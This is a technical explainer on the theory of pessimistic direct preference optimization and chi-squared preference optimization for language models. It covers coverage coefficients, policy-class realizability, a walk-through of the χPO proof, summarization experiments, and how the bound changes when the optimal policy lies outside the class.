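# Guarantees for pessimistic direct preference optimization when the policy class is misspecified

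## What do these guarantees promise, and what does policy-class realizability assume?

Preference optimization is a stage of language-model training in which developers adjust a model to human judgments about which of two responses is better. In the offline version, they collect all the judgments before training starts and add none during it. This keeps training cheap, but the model can drift towards responses that nobody has judged, where its learned estimate of quality may be badly wrong. Researchers call the resulting fall in true quality overoptimization, and several groups have proposed "pessimistic" training methods with theorems that bound it. Nearly all of these theorems assume policy-class realizability, which means roughly that the family of models under training contains the ideal one.

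### Comparisons, rewards and the gap

In this literature, a language model is a policy π that assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. The starting model is the reference policy, π_ref. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard set-up, in which a prompt is drawn from a fixed distribution, the reference policy generates two responses independently, and someone picks the better one. Repeating this n times produces the data set.

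The picks are noisy, and the Bradley-Terry model describes the noise. Each response has a true reward r*(x, y), which the learner never sees, and

P(y beats y′) = σ( r*(x, y) − r*(x, y′) ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73 percent of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88 percent. These probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change them.

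J(π) is the average true reward of the responses that policy π produces. The learner outputs a policy π̂, and a guarantee is an upper bound on J(π*) − J(π̂), the gap between π̂ and a comparison policy π*. The comparison policy can be any policy, not just the best one, and the theorem shows how the bound depends on that choice.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from an older objective, which rewards quality and penalizes departure from the reference policy:

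maximize J(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π/π_ref), and β is the regularization strength. Suppose for a moment that the reward r is known. For each prompt the objective then equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_β), where

π_β(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions coincide. So π_β is the maximizer. Taking logarithms turns the formula around:

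r(x, y) = β log( π_β(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which no one can compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels from any difference of two rewards, and differences are all that the Bradley-Terry model uses. Put the difference into that model, replace π_β by a trainable policy π, and maximize the likelihood of the observed picks. The result is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

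loss(π) = − average of log σ( β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] ),

with y_w the preferred response and y_l the other. No separate reward model appears. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) plays its part, and for that reason it goes by the name of implicit reward.

The formula for π_β comes from a maximum over all policies, which the appendix of the DPO paper calls "a general non-parametric policy class". Training searches a smaller class Π of networks with one architecture and varying weights. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) base their whole analysis on this mismatch in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function is, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, the implicit reward of some policy, and they conclude that their change of variables loses no generality. This is correct for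 the set of all policies, but the policy that matches a given reward may not belong to Π.

### Coverage and pessimism

The responses in the data come from the reference policy, so the learner knows most about the responses that this policy often writes. The coverage coefficient measures how far another policy strays from them:

C^π = average, under π, of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x).

Suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B, to which the reference policy gives probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. The reference policy itself has the lowest possible coefficient, 1. A policy that always answers A has a coefficient of 1/0.99, or about 1.01. One that chooses by a fair coin toss has 0.5 × (0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × (0.5/0.01), or about 25, and one that always answers B has 100. Useful data are also scarce, because the learner gains information only from pairs with one A and one B, which make up about one in fifty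 comparisons. After 50 comparisons, there is still a better than one-in-three chance that B has never appeared.

The reason for using this particular ratio is a short inequality. Suppose that a learned reward, compared with the true one, has a root-mean-square error of ε in its reward differences, on pairs drawn from the reference policy. Now draw one response of the pair from π instead. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the average error is at most ε√(C^π). Huang and colleagues use this to show that the gap J(π*) − J(π̂) is at most of order

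ε · √(C^π* + C^π̂).

The first coefficient belongs to the comparison policy, and whoever states the theorem can choose a well-covered one. The second belongs to the policy that training outputs. Without further precautions, the analyst can't control which policy that is and has to assume the worst case over the class, max C^π for π in Π. A guarantee that depends on this maximum is called an all-policy guarantee, while a single-policy guarantee depends only on C^π*.

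For language models the difference is enormous. A policy that always gives the same answer to a prompt has a coefficient of one over that answer's reference probability. If the answer is 100 tokens long and the reference policy gives each token probability one half, the coefficient is 2^100. An all-policy guarantee over a class that contains anything like this policy is worthless. (The same arithmetic limits single-policy guarantees. A comparison policy with a small coefficient has to spread its probability over many responses, much as the reference policy does.)

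Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee convergence to the optimal policy. Global coverage means that a single upper bound on π/π_ref holds for every policy, prompt and response. Online methods, which keep sampling from the current model during training, need such a bound only for policies within some KL divergence of the reference policy.

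DPO's objective penalizes leaving the reference policy, but DPO still fares this badly because the KL penalty grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, while the coverage coefficient grows with the ratio itself. For example, if a policy gives probability 0.1 to a response whose reference probability is about 4.5 in a million, its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.9, but its coverage coefficient is about 2,200.

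Offline reinforcement learning addresses this problem with pessimism. The learner judges each policy by its estimated value minus a penalty for uncertainty, which grows as coverage gets worse. The learner then chooses a policy with a very large coefficient only if its estimated reward is high enough to offset the penalty, which is why C^π̂ drops out of the bound.

Huang and colleagues give a small example with one prompt and four responses. The reference policy writes a₀ with probability 1/2, a₁ and a₂ with probability 1/(2n) each, and a filler response otherwise. The learner knows that a₀ is worth 1/2, the filler is worth 0, and one of a₁ and a₂ is worth 1 and the other 0. For large n, the chance that neither a₁ nor a₂ occurs in the n comparisons is about 14 percent. Both hypotheses then fit the data equally well, so the learner may choose the wrong one. If it wrongly concludes that a₂ is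 the good response, DPO with β at or below 1/(2 log n) puts at least as much probability on a₂, which is worth 0, as on a₀, and its shortfall against a₀ does not shrink as n grows. A larger β holds the policy too close to the reference policy in general, and the same paper uses a more elaborate construction to rule out every choice of β.

Now subtract β·C^π from each policy's estimated reward. Always answering a₂ scores 1 − 2nβ, and always answering a₀ scores 1/2 − 2β. With β around 1/√n the first number is far below zero, so the learner stays away from a₂. No method could hope to find a₁ here, because the data contain no trace of it. Doing nearly as well as a₀ is a fair demand, though, and a single-policy guarantee meets it: its gap shrinks like √(C^π*/n), and the coefficient of a₀ is 2. The reference policy has coefficient 1, so the same guarantee also implies that training never ends much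 below its starting point. (The method that the paper builds on this penalty is χ²-preference optimization, a small change to the DPO loss.)

In this example, the policy class contains the right policy under either hypothesis. Overoptimization can therefore occur even when the class is well specified, and the pessimistic theorems cover that case.

### Realizability, one β at a time

Policy-class realizability is the assumption that the policy class Π contains π_β, the policy that maximizes true reward minus β times a penalty over all policies. DPO uses the KL divergence as the penalty and the pessimistic variants use a stronger one, but the assumption has the same form.

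Assuming that Π contains the optimal policy π_β is equivalent to assuming that some policy in Π has an implicit reward equal to the true reward r*, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. If π_β is in Π, the rearranged formula above shows that its implicit reward has this form, so it reproduces every true reward difference. Conversely, if some policy in Π has an implicit reward with the right differences, then that policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r*/β), so it is π_β. This equivalence holds only for implicit rewards. A separate reward model has its own class, and *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) studies the case in which that class contains the true reward but the policy class lacks the optimal policy.

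The realizability assumption is used to estimate ε. If some policy in the class has the correct reward differences, maximum likelihood makes the mean squared error on reference-policy pairs shrink in proportion to log|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of policies in a finite class and n is the number of comparisons. This part of the error is called statistical error. If no policy in the class has the correct reward differences, the class is misspecified, and the error levels off at a positive value no matter how many comparisons are collected.

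Gopalan and colleagues argue by counting dimensions that a real network is unlikely to satisfy the assumption exactly. A reward function has one free number for each prompt-response pair, and a network has far fewer parameters than there are pairs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 responses of length 20 alone. The implicit rewards of the class therefore form a thin, curved surface in the space of all reward functions, and it would be a coincidence if the true reward fell exactly on it. This is a good argument against exact realizability, but we can infer little from it about how far the true reward is from the surface, since human preferences have structure and networks may capture much of it.

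The distance is what the approximation error measures:

ε_app = the minimum, over π in Π, of the root-mean-square gap between true and implicit reward differences, on pairs drawn from the reference policy.

A toy class shows how shared parameters produce such a gap. Suppose there are two equally likely prompts with two responses each, and the reference policy chooses evenly between the responses. The class has a single parameter θ, which sets the log-odds of the first response on both prompts, so the implicit reward difference is βθ on both. If the first response's true reward is higher by 3 on one prompt and by 1 on the other, no θ can match both differences. The best fit is βθ = 2, which is off by 1 on each prompt. Half of all pairs consist of the same response twice and contribute no error, so ε_app is √(1/2), about 0.71.

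Changing β makes no difference here, because βθ takes the same range of values for any β. This is special to classes whose log-odds are linear in unbounded parameters. If the log-odds are instead θ on the first prompt and θ² on the second, an exact fit requires βθ = 3 and βθ² = 1, which happens only at θ = 1/3 and β = 9. Realizability therefore holds only at β = 9; at β = 1 the approximation error is about 0.92. In general, the implicit rewards of a class are β times a fixed set of log-ratios, and if that set is curved, the rewards may include r* at one β but not at another.

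Whether a policy class is realizable depends on β, because each β has its own optimal policy that the class must contain. The pessimistic theorems tune β to the amount of data, typically in proportion to 1/√n, so the required policy changes as the data grows. Huang and colleagues fix β before they state the assumption. In one corollary, they avoid the difficulty by starting from a class of reward functions that contains r* and building a new policy class from it for each β, which a developer who trains one fixed architecture cannot do.

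### What a theorem can still say

When realizability fails, at best the old bound still holds with an added approximation term. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) gives bounds of this kind for log-linear policies when the true reward is not linear in the features. For training with a separate reward model, the added term is twice an approximation constant. For DPO, it is the smaller of that quantity and a multiple of β times the KL divergence between the best log-linear approximation and the true optimum. More data shrinks the rest of the bound but not the added term.

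Some methods need an extra condition to obtain such a term. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025), which assumes exact realizability, explains why. With unlimited data, training selects the policy in the class that best fits the preferences, which may not be the one closest to the optimum. Bounding the selected policy's distance from the optimum by that of the closest policy requires a further assumption, roughly that the training objective worsens in proportion to the distance from the optimum. The paper leaves a full theory of misspecification to later work.

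An agnostic guarantee asks for something else. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as the demand that J(π̂) come within a small ε of the maximum of J over Π, with no assumption that Π contains an optimal policy. The term comes from supervised learning, where the theory is more or less complete: for a classifier, picking the member of the class with the fewest errors on the sample achieves the goal whenever the class has finite VC dimension, a standard measure of its size. (Li's optimum is the policy with the highest reward and no penalty, so his "realizable" differs a little from the sense used above.)

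An agnostic guarantee and a bound with an approximation term can differ greatly. In the first toy class, which has the same log-odds on both prompts, the policies approach the rule "always give the first response" as θ grows. The first response is the better one on both prompts, so the class contains policies arbitrarily close to the best achievable J, yet its approximation error is 0.71 at every β. An agnostic guarantee would require the learner to find a policy near that rule, while a bound with an approximation term would allow a shortfall that never goes away.

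The remaining possibility is that there is no bound at all, which is how Gopalan and colleagues see DPO. They write that when the true reward is outside the set of implicit rewards the policy class can represent, the resulting policies "enjoy no guarantees". They construct a case in which DPO ends with a lower average reward than the reference policy despite unlimited data. This counterexample rules out any general theorem that DPO never makes the model worse under misspecification, though it does not show that real training runs behave this way.

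### A wrong class or a wrong preference model

All of this assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is true and the policy class is too small. The preference model can also be wrong, and the word "misspecification" often covers both faults. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) separate them in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a preference are the difference between two rewards, so for any three responses, the log-odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A must sum to zero. Suppose people prefer A to B 73 percent of the time, and B to C 73 percent of the time. Each figure corresponds to log-odds of 1, so the log-odds of A over C must be 2, which corresponds to 88 percent. If people prefer A to C only 73 percent of the time, their ranking is still consistent, but no reward function reproduces all three percentages.

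Wills and colleagues average the square of this discrepancy over random triples of responses and call the result the triangle-curl. They show that the lowest value of DPO's logistic loss within the class exceeds the lowest possible value by at most one eighth of a squared approximation error plus one twenty-fourth of the triangle-curl. With finite data, the bound also includes an estimation term. A larger network reduces the approximation error but not the triangle-curl, which depends only on people's preferences. When the preference probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the triangle-curl also sets a lower bound on the excess loss of any bounded score model, however large.

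If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the triangle-curl is zero and the bound reduces to ε_app²/8. A small approximation error then guarantees that some policy in the class predicts the comparisons nearly as well as possible. The guarantee covers prediction on pairs from the reference policy. Wills and colleagues add that even if a model agreed perfectly with people's preferences, always raising the preferred response's probability relative to the other's, this would not show that it writes better responses, because both probabilities can fall while the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's increases.

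## How does chi-squared preference optimization obtain its bound, and where does the proof need realizability?

Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) changes one function in the DPO loss. Huang and colleagues prove a limit on how bad the χPO-trained policy's own responses can be, which good predictions on pairs from the reference policy do not guarantee by themselves. Their proof has five steps and uses realizability directly in only one, where they bound the error of maximum likelihood.

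### The link function and the penalty behind it

Write z for the ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). In DPO, the implicit reward of a response is β log z. χPO replaces the logarithm with the link function

φ(z) = z + log z,

so the implicit reward becomes βφ(z), and training maximizes the sum over all comparisons of

log σ( clip[ βφ(z_w) − βφ(z_l) ] ).

Here z_w is the ratio for the preferred response and z_l is the ratio for the other response. True rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and the clip replaces any difference outside [−2R_max, 2R_max] with the nearer endpoint.

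The two links nearly agree for small ratios, where the logarithm dominates, but differ greatly for large ones. Making a response a thousand times as likely as under the reference policy adds 6.9β to its implicit reward in DPO and about 1,006β in χPO. So a given difference in learned reward changes a χPO policy much less. If R_max is 1 and β is 0.05, the policy that optimizes DPO's objective can make a response up to e^20, or about 485 million, times as likely as under the reference policy, while the policy that optimizes χPO's can make it at most 21 times as likely.

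The link comes from a penalty. Take a convex function f and let D_f(π) be the average of f(z) over responses from the reference policy. Under certain conditions, the policy that maximizes J(π) − β·D_f(π) satisfies

r*(x, y) = β f′(z) + a term that depends only on the prompt,

which is all that the DPO derivation needs. For the KL divergence, f(z) = z log z and f′(z) = log z + 1. The 1 cancels from reward differences, and the DPO loss follows. For the chi-squared divergence, f(z) = ½(z − 1)². This divergence equals (C^π − 1)/2, so penalizing it amounts to penalizing the coverage coefficient.

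The substitution fails if the chi-squared penalty is used alone. The formula for r* is a first-order condition, which can fail when the best policy gives some response zero probability, since that probability cannot go any lower. The KL penalty prevents this because its slope falls to minus infinity as z approaches zero, but the slope of the chi-squared penalty at zero is only −1. Suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B, which the reference policy chooses equally often, and A's reward is higher by d. The chi-squared optimum gives A a probability of ½ + d/(4β) when d is below 2β, and a probability of 1 otherwise. DPO relies on recovering d from the policy, which is impossible when d is above 2β because every such d gives the same policy, "always answer A". With β = 0.05, this happens for every reward difference above 0.1.

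Huang and colleagues therefore add the two penalties. Their sum is the f-divergence with f(z) = ½(z − 1)² + z log z, whose derivative, z + log z, is the link function of χPO. The chi-squared part provides the pessimism, and the KL part keeps every probability above zero. The KL part can have any positive weight γ up to 1, which makes the link z + γ log z and changes only the constants in the theorem. But γ also changes the regularized optimum, which is the policy that the class must contain. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem may not fully capture the practical consequences of the choice of γ.

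### The three terms of the theorem

Besides the Bradley-Terry model, the theorem has two assumptions, both for a fixed β. One is policy-class realizability, where π_β is now the optimum under the mixed penalty. The other is a bound on implicit rewards. For some number V_max ≥ R_max, every policy in Π satisfies

| βφ(z) − βφ(z′) | ≤ V_max

for every prompt and every two responses, with ratios z and z′. Let L stand for log(|Π|/δ). Then with probability at least 1 − δ, and up to numerical constants, every comparison policy π* satisfies

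J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ V_max e^(2R_max) · √(C^π* L/n) + β·C^π* + V_max² e^(4R_max) L/(βn).

The first term is the error from evaluating π* on data that another policy generated. The second is the bias from the penalty, which makes π* look worse than it is, and more so when β is large. The third is the remaining overoptimization, which grows as β shrinks. The bound does not include the coverage coefficient of π̂, so this is a single-policy guarantee.

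The exponential factor comes from the Bradley-Terry model. The preference data record only which response wins, and win rates flatten out as the reward difference grows. A response whose reward is higher by 5 wins 99.3 percent of the time, and a difference of 6 raises that only to 99.8 percent, so a tiny error in an estimated win rate becomes a large error in reward. The factor e^(2R_max) is about 7 for a reward range of 1 and about 22,000 for a range of 5. Huang and colleagues regard it as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model and note that all earlier analyses contain it.

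Raising β increases one of the last two terms and decreases the other, so the user has to balance them. If the user knows the comparison policy's coverage coefficient C^π*, setting β proportional to 1/√(n·C^π*) makes the whole bound of order √(C^π*/n). Without that knowledge, setting β proportional to 1/√n gives a bound of order C^π*/√n against every comparison policy. For a policy with coefficient 100, the second choice needs a hundred times as many comparisons to reach the same bound. In the corollary that builds the policy class from a reward class, a single β achieves the better rate against all policies. But that β depends on the policies' true values and coverage coefficients, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose it from data.

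The appendix gives explicit constants, so the bound can be computed for a specific case. Suppose R_max is 1, V_max is 2, the class has 24 million policies, δ is 0.05, the comparison policy has coefficient 2, and there are 92,900 comparisons, about as many as in the paper's experiment. With the tuned β, the bound is about 21, but the gap can't exceed 1 when rewards are between 0 and 1. The bound drops below 1 at around 40 million comparisons. The theorem shows how the gap scales and which coverage coefficients matter, but it gives no useful guarantee for a training run of ordinary size.

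### The proof

The proof centers on the implicit reward of the trained policy, r̂ = βφ(π̂/π_ref). Training with χPO amounts to choosing a reward function by maximum likelihood from the implicit rewards of the policies in Π.

The proof first bounds the error of this fit, and this step needs realizability. Each policy in Π predicts a win rate for every pair of responses. If π_β is in Π, one of these predictors is exactly right, because π_β reproduces every true reward difference and none exceeds R_max, so the clip doesn't change them. Take a policy whose predictions lie at squared Hellinger distance h from the truth, on average over reference-policy pairs. (Hellinger distance is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.) The chance that this policy fits n comparisons at least as well as the true predictor is at most (1 − h/2)^n, which is at most e^(−nh/2). Summing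 these chances over the class shows that, with probability 1 − δ, no policy with h above 2L/n fits as well as the true predictor. Since π̂ fits best of all the policies in Π, it fits at least as well as the true predictor, so its h is at most 2L/n.

The last inference fails if Π does not contain π_β. The policy π̂ still has the highest likelihood in the class, but that likelihood may be lower than the true predictor's, so the argument gives no bound on h.

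To get from win rates to rewards, the proof has to undo the sigmoid function σ, and here it picks up the exponential factor. Let ε_stat be the root-mean-square error of the clipped reward differences on reference-policy pairs. Then

ε_stat² ≤ 128 R_max² e^(4R_max) L/n.

Thanks to the clip, this bound does not involve V_max.

The second step extends the estimate from the reference policy to another policy π, using the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality that motivated the coverage coefficient. The factor √(C^π) arises because an average under π is an average under π_ref with weights z, and the average of z² under π_ref is C^π. The chi-squared penalty therefore grows with C^π, which also appears in the bound on the error under π.

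There is a complication, because ε_stat describes clipped differences and the rest of the proof needs r̂ itself. When the clip changes a difference, the unclipped value lies beyond 2R_max while the true one is at most R_max, so the clipped value is wrong by at least R_max. Such pairs can make up at most a fraction ε_stat²/R_max² of reference-policy pairs, or the mean squared error would be larger than it is. On each of them the clip removes at most V_max. Putting the two parts together, the average error when one response comes from π and the other from π_ref is at most

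(1 + V_max/R_max) · √(C^π) · ε_stat.

Huang and colleagues list realizability among the conditions of this lemma, but the derivation uses only the range of the true rewards and the bound V_max. Realizability matters here only because it makes ε_stat small.

Next comes a lemma about any policy π̄ that gives every response a positive probability. Let z̄ be its ratio to the reference policy and r̄ = βf′(z̄) its implicit reward. Then π̄ maximizes

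(average of r̄ under π) − β·D_f(π)

over all policies π. In other words, every such policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. Huang and colleagues prove this by checking the optimality conditions of a constrained problem, but there is a shorter way. A convex function lies above its tangents:

f(z) ≥ f(z̄) + f′(z̄)·(z − z̄).

Averaging over responses from π_ref and multiplying by β gives

β·D_f(π) ≥ β·D_f(π̄) + (average of r̄ under π) − (average of r̄ under π̄),

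which is the lemma with its terms rearranged.

This argument does not use data, a preference model or realizability, so the lemma holds even for a policy that was poorly trained or comes from a badly misspecified class. It also holds for DPO with the KL penalty, so it does not distinguish χPO from DPO. The proof uses the lemma to show that π̂ does at least as well as π* on a penalized objective, even though training never computed that objective. The reward in this objective is r̂, which may be wrong.

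Let Ĵ(π) be the average of r̂ under π minus β times the mixed penalty. The lemma gives Ĵ(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π̂), and therefore

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [ J(π*) − Ĵ(π*) ] + [ Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂) ].

Implicit rewards contain an arbitrary shift for each prompt, which the proof cancels by measuring all values relative to the reference policy's. The first bracket is the amount by which the penalized estimate undervalues the comparison policy. It is at most s√(C^π*), where s = (1 + V_max/R_max)·ε_stat, plus the penalty on π*, which is of order β·C^π*. The appendix bounds the KL divergence here by the chi-squared divergence. Because the paper defines the chi-squared divergence with a factor of one half, the correct bound is twice that divergence, but this changes only a constant.

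The second bracket is the amount by which the estimate overvalues π̂, and it contains the coefficient C^π̂ that the theorem has to avoid. Up to a small constant, it is at most

s√(C^π̂) − (β/2)·C^π̂.

The estimation error grows with the square root of the coefficient, while the penalty grows linearly. The penalty is therefore larger once the coefficient is large enough, and the expression never exceeds s²/(2β), whatever policy training produces. If s = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the most that π̂ can gain from errors in its reward is 0.1, at a coefficient of 4. At a coefficient of 100, the expression is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. A KL penalty would not give such a bound. For a policy that always gives the same answer and has coefficient 100, the KL divergence is log 100 ≈ 4.6, so the penalty is only 0.23 and an overestimate of 0.77 remains possible.

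Adding the inequalities and substituting the bound on ε_stat gives the theorem. Only the bound on ε_stat requires π_β to be in the policy class.

### The range of implicit rewards

The assumption about V_max is a strong condition on a class of language models. Every policy has some response whose ratio to the reference policy is at most 1, so the assumption limits every ratio in the class to about V_max/β. This is already a form of coverage for all policies. Huang and colleagues argue that the theorem is still not trivial, because inserting this limit into an all-policy guarantee would give a looser result. At the best choice of β, the gap would shrink like n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving it would take eight times the data instead of four times.

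V_max can be very large for real networks. Suppose a policy gives each token of a 100-token response probability 0.6 where the reference policy gives 0.5. The ratio for the whole response is 1.2^100, or about 83 million. With β = 0.05, the implicit reward is about 0.9 in DPO and more than 4 million in χPO. The linear part of the link, which is responsible for the pessimism, also widens the range of implicit rewards. If the class contains this policy, V_max and the factor in front of the bound are both in the millions. Clipping inside the loss does not help, because V_max enters the bound again when the proof moves from clipped to unclipped rewards.

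The paper filters the class by removing every policy with an implicit reward difference above 2R_max, so V_max becomes 2R_max. This loses nothing essential because the implicit reward differences of π_β equal the true ones. That reasoning depends on realizability too. If Π does not contain π_β, the filter may remove the policy that fits best. The approximation error is an average, so a policy can have a small error and still be far off on one rare pair of responses, which can be enough for the filter to remove it.

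It is also doubtful whether anyone can apply the filter. Huang and colleagues write in the main text that V_max can be measured and controlled in practice, but they concede in an appendix that bounding it may not always be practical, since that would require checking all pairs of response probabilities for each policy. They also warn against capping the implicit reward of each response separately. The implicit reward of π_β matches the true reward only after an unknown shift for each prompt, so such a cap could remove π_β from the class.

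The same appendix analyses a method that avoids V_max by training a separate reward model, whose outputs the developer can easily keep between 0 and R_max. It then trains the policy to maximize this learned reward minus β times a smoothed penalty. The penalty is the average under π of π/(π_ref + ηπ), which never exceeds 1/η. The bound has R_max in place of V_max, plus one term for the number of unlabelled prompts and one for imperfect optimization. But it needs two realizability assumptions, that the reward class contains r* and that the policy class contains the optimum of the smoothed objective.

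### The summarization experiment and later tests

The training experiment that accompanies the theorem is small and dates from 2024. Huang and colleagues trained Pythia-1b, a one-billion-parameter language model, on TL;DR, a collection of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4o then judged the trained model's summaries of 512 posts against the summaries in the data set. The table gives win rates in percent, with standard errors over three random seeds.

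| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

With β = 0.05 and one epoch, a standard setting for DPO, the two methods are indistinguishable. Both also get their best results there, so a developer who tunes DPO well gains nothing measurable from χPO. The methods differ when training goes on too long or β is too small. After four epochs χPO is ahead by ten points at β = 0.05, though its own result has also worsened, and at β = 0.005 DPO collapses while χPO stays slightly above 50 percent. This pattern fits the theory, but χPO is more strongly regularized at the same β because it adds a second penalty, and the paper's measurements show that it stays much closer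 to the reference policy.

Most of these χPO runs did not use the link function z + log z either. To keep training stable, Huang and colleagues used z^α + γ log z and tried α = 1/4 and α = 1, with two values of γ. Their settings list α as 1.25 and 2.00, presumably meaning 1 + α. If so, only the run with β = 0.05 and two epochs used the theorem's link, and the other five used the much flatter z^(1/4). They say that their proof method also covers these links, with slower rates, but they do not give the analysis. χPO also has a further small advantage because DPO has no comparable parameters to tune.

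The experiment does not measure misspecification. The true reward behind the human comparisons is unknown, so nobody can compute how far it is from the implicit rewards that Pythia-1b can represent. Both methods trained the same network, and the paper does not vary the size of the policy class. The results are equally consistent with a class that nearly contains π_β and with one that is far from containing it, where the penalty keeps the policy near its starting point.

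Later work supports the finding about DPO more clearly than it supports χPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) uses a similar design with a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained for four epochs on TL;DR. DPO's win rate against the starting model drops well below 50 percent by the second epoch. The paper's own method, SquaredPO, resists overoptimization better than χPO in this test. It also matches χPO on AlpacaEval and beats it on MT-Bench, two general benchmarks of chat quality. This comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, but it suggests that chi-squared regularization is not the only way to obtain the robustness seen in the 2024 experiment. The proof above does not directly extend to the paper's nonconvex penalties, because the self-optimality lemma requires a convex f.

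*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) also identifies a mismatch between the offline data and the trained policy as the problem, but corrects for it by reweighting the data, and reports better results than other regularization methods. The Llama experiment is more relevant to misspecification, though not by design. It used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank correction to them. This makes the policy class smaller than the full network's, so exact realizability is even less plausible, but the comparison on TL;DR varies the loss and the number of epochs, not the policy class.

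## What happens to the chi-squared bound when the optimum lies outside the class?

The χPO proof needs π_β in the policy class only to show that maximum likelihood makes the reward error small. If the class lacks π_β, the bound on that error also includes the approximation error, which the rest of the proof carries into the final guarantee. Huang and colleagues do not work this out, and there seems to be no published version elsewhere. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* says only that such results should have a statistical term plus an approximation term. The bound below therefore comes from a reading of the χPO proof and is not a theorem from the literature.

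### Maximum likelihood without a correct policy

Let π° be the policy in Π whose implicit reward is closest to the true reward, so that its error is ε_app. The clip in the χPO loss never increases this error. True reward differences lie between −R_max and R_max, so whenever the clip moves an implicit difference to the nearer end of [−2R_max, 2R_max], it brings that difference closer to the true one.

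Without realizability, the only guarantee is that the trained policy π̂ fits the data at least as well as π°, so we need to bound how much worse π° does than the true predictor. If an implicit reward difference is off by d, its expected logistic loss exceeds the minimum by at most d²/8. The average of this excess over pairs is at most ε_app²/8, the same approximation term as in the bound of Wills and colleagues.

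On a particular data set π° may do worse than its average. The clip limits the damage, because the losses of π° and the true predictor on any one comparison differ by at most |d|, which is now at most 3R_max. Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound for sums of bounded independent terms with small variance, then shows that with probability at least 1 − δ the total log-likelihood of π° trails that of the true predictor by at most

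t = n·ε_app²/4 + c(1 + R_max)·L,

where c is a numerical constant and L is log(|Π|/δ) as before. A policy at squared Hellinger distance h from the truth has a chance of at most e^(t/2)·e^(−nh/2) of coming within t of the true predictor. Summing over the class gives, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

h(π̂) ≤ (t + 2L)/n = ε_app²/4 + a constant times (1 + R_max)·L/n.

Statisticians call this an oracle inequality because it compares the trained policy with the one an oracle who knew the truth would pick from the class. When ε_app is zero, only the L/n term remains, as in the original proof.

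It remains to turn win rates back into rewards. Let e be the root-mean-square error of the clipped reward differences of π̂ on reference-policy pairs. Then

e² ≤ ε_stat² + κ·ε_app²,

where ε_stat² now stands for a term that shrinks like 1/n. The conversion that Huang and colleagues use gives κ = 16·R_max²·e^(4R_max), which for a reward range of 1 multiplies the approximation error by about 30.

This is far too pessimistic when data are plentiful. With unlimited data, the expected loss of π̂ exceeds the minimum by at most ε_app²/8, since π° is available and does no worse than that. The slope of the sigmoid between −2R_max and 2R_max is at least 1/(4cosh²(R_max)), so the same excess loss is at least e²/(8cosh²(R_max)). Combining the two gives

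e ≤ cosh(R_max)·ε_app.

The factor, which is the ratio of the error of the solution found to that of the best solution in the class, is 1.54 for a reward range of 1 and 74 for a range of 5. *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation* (2023) calls this ratio the "approximation factor" and notes that it is often large in existing reinforcement learning bounds. Here a wide reward range makes both the factor and the statistical error large, for the same reason.

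The calculation also establishes the extra condition that *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* requires, though only for this one loss. A policy with a large reward error must have a noticeably higher expected loss, because the clip keeps all predictions in the region where the sigmoid has some slope. The best-fitting policy therefore can't have a much larger reward error than the policy in the class closest to the true reward.

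### A floor that grows with coverage

The other steps of the proof work for a reward error of any origin. Writing e² for the total squared error and leaving out V_max and numerical factors, the bound becomes

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ √(C^π*·e²) + β·C^π* + e²/β.

The bound still doesn't include C^π̂, the coefficient of the trained policy, so it remains a single-policy guarantee. The comparison policy π* also need not belong to Π. Both features have precedent in older work on offline reinforcement learning. *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a bound with explicit terms for violations of realizability, and explains that a slight change to the analysis would allow comparison with policies outside the class, as long as the coverage coefficient includes them.

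The omitted factor, 1 + V_max/R_max, multiplies e wherever e occurs. Filtering the class to reduce V_max may remove π°, so keeping ε_app small may require a large V_max.

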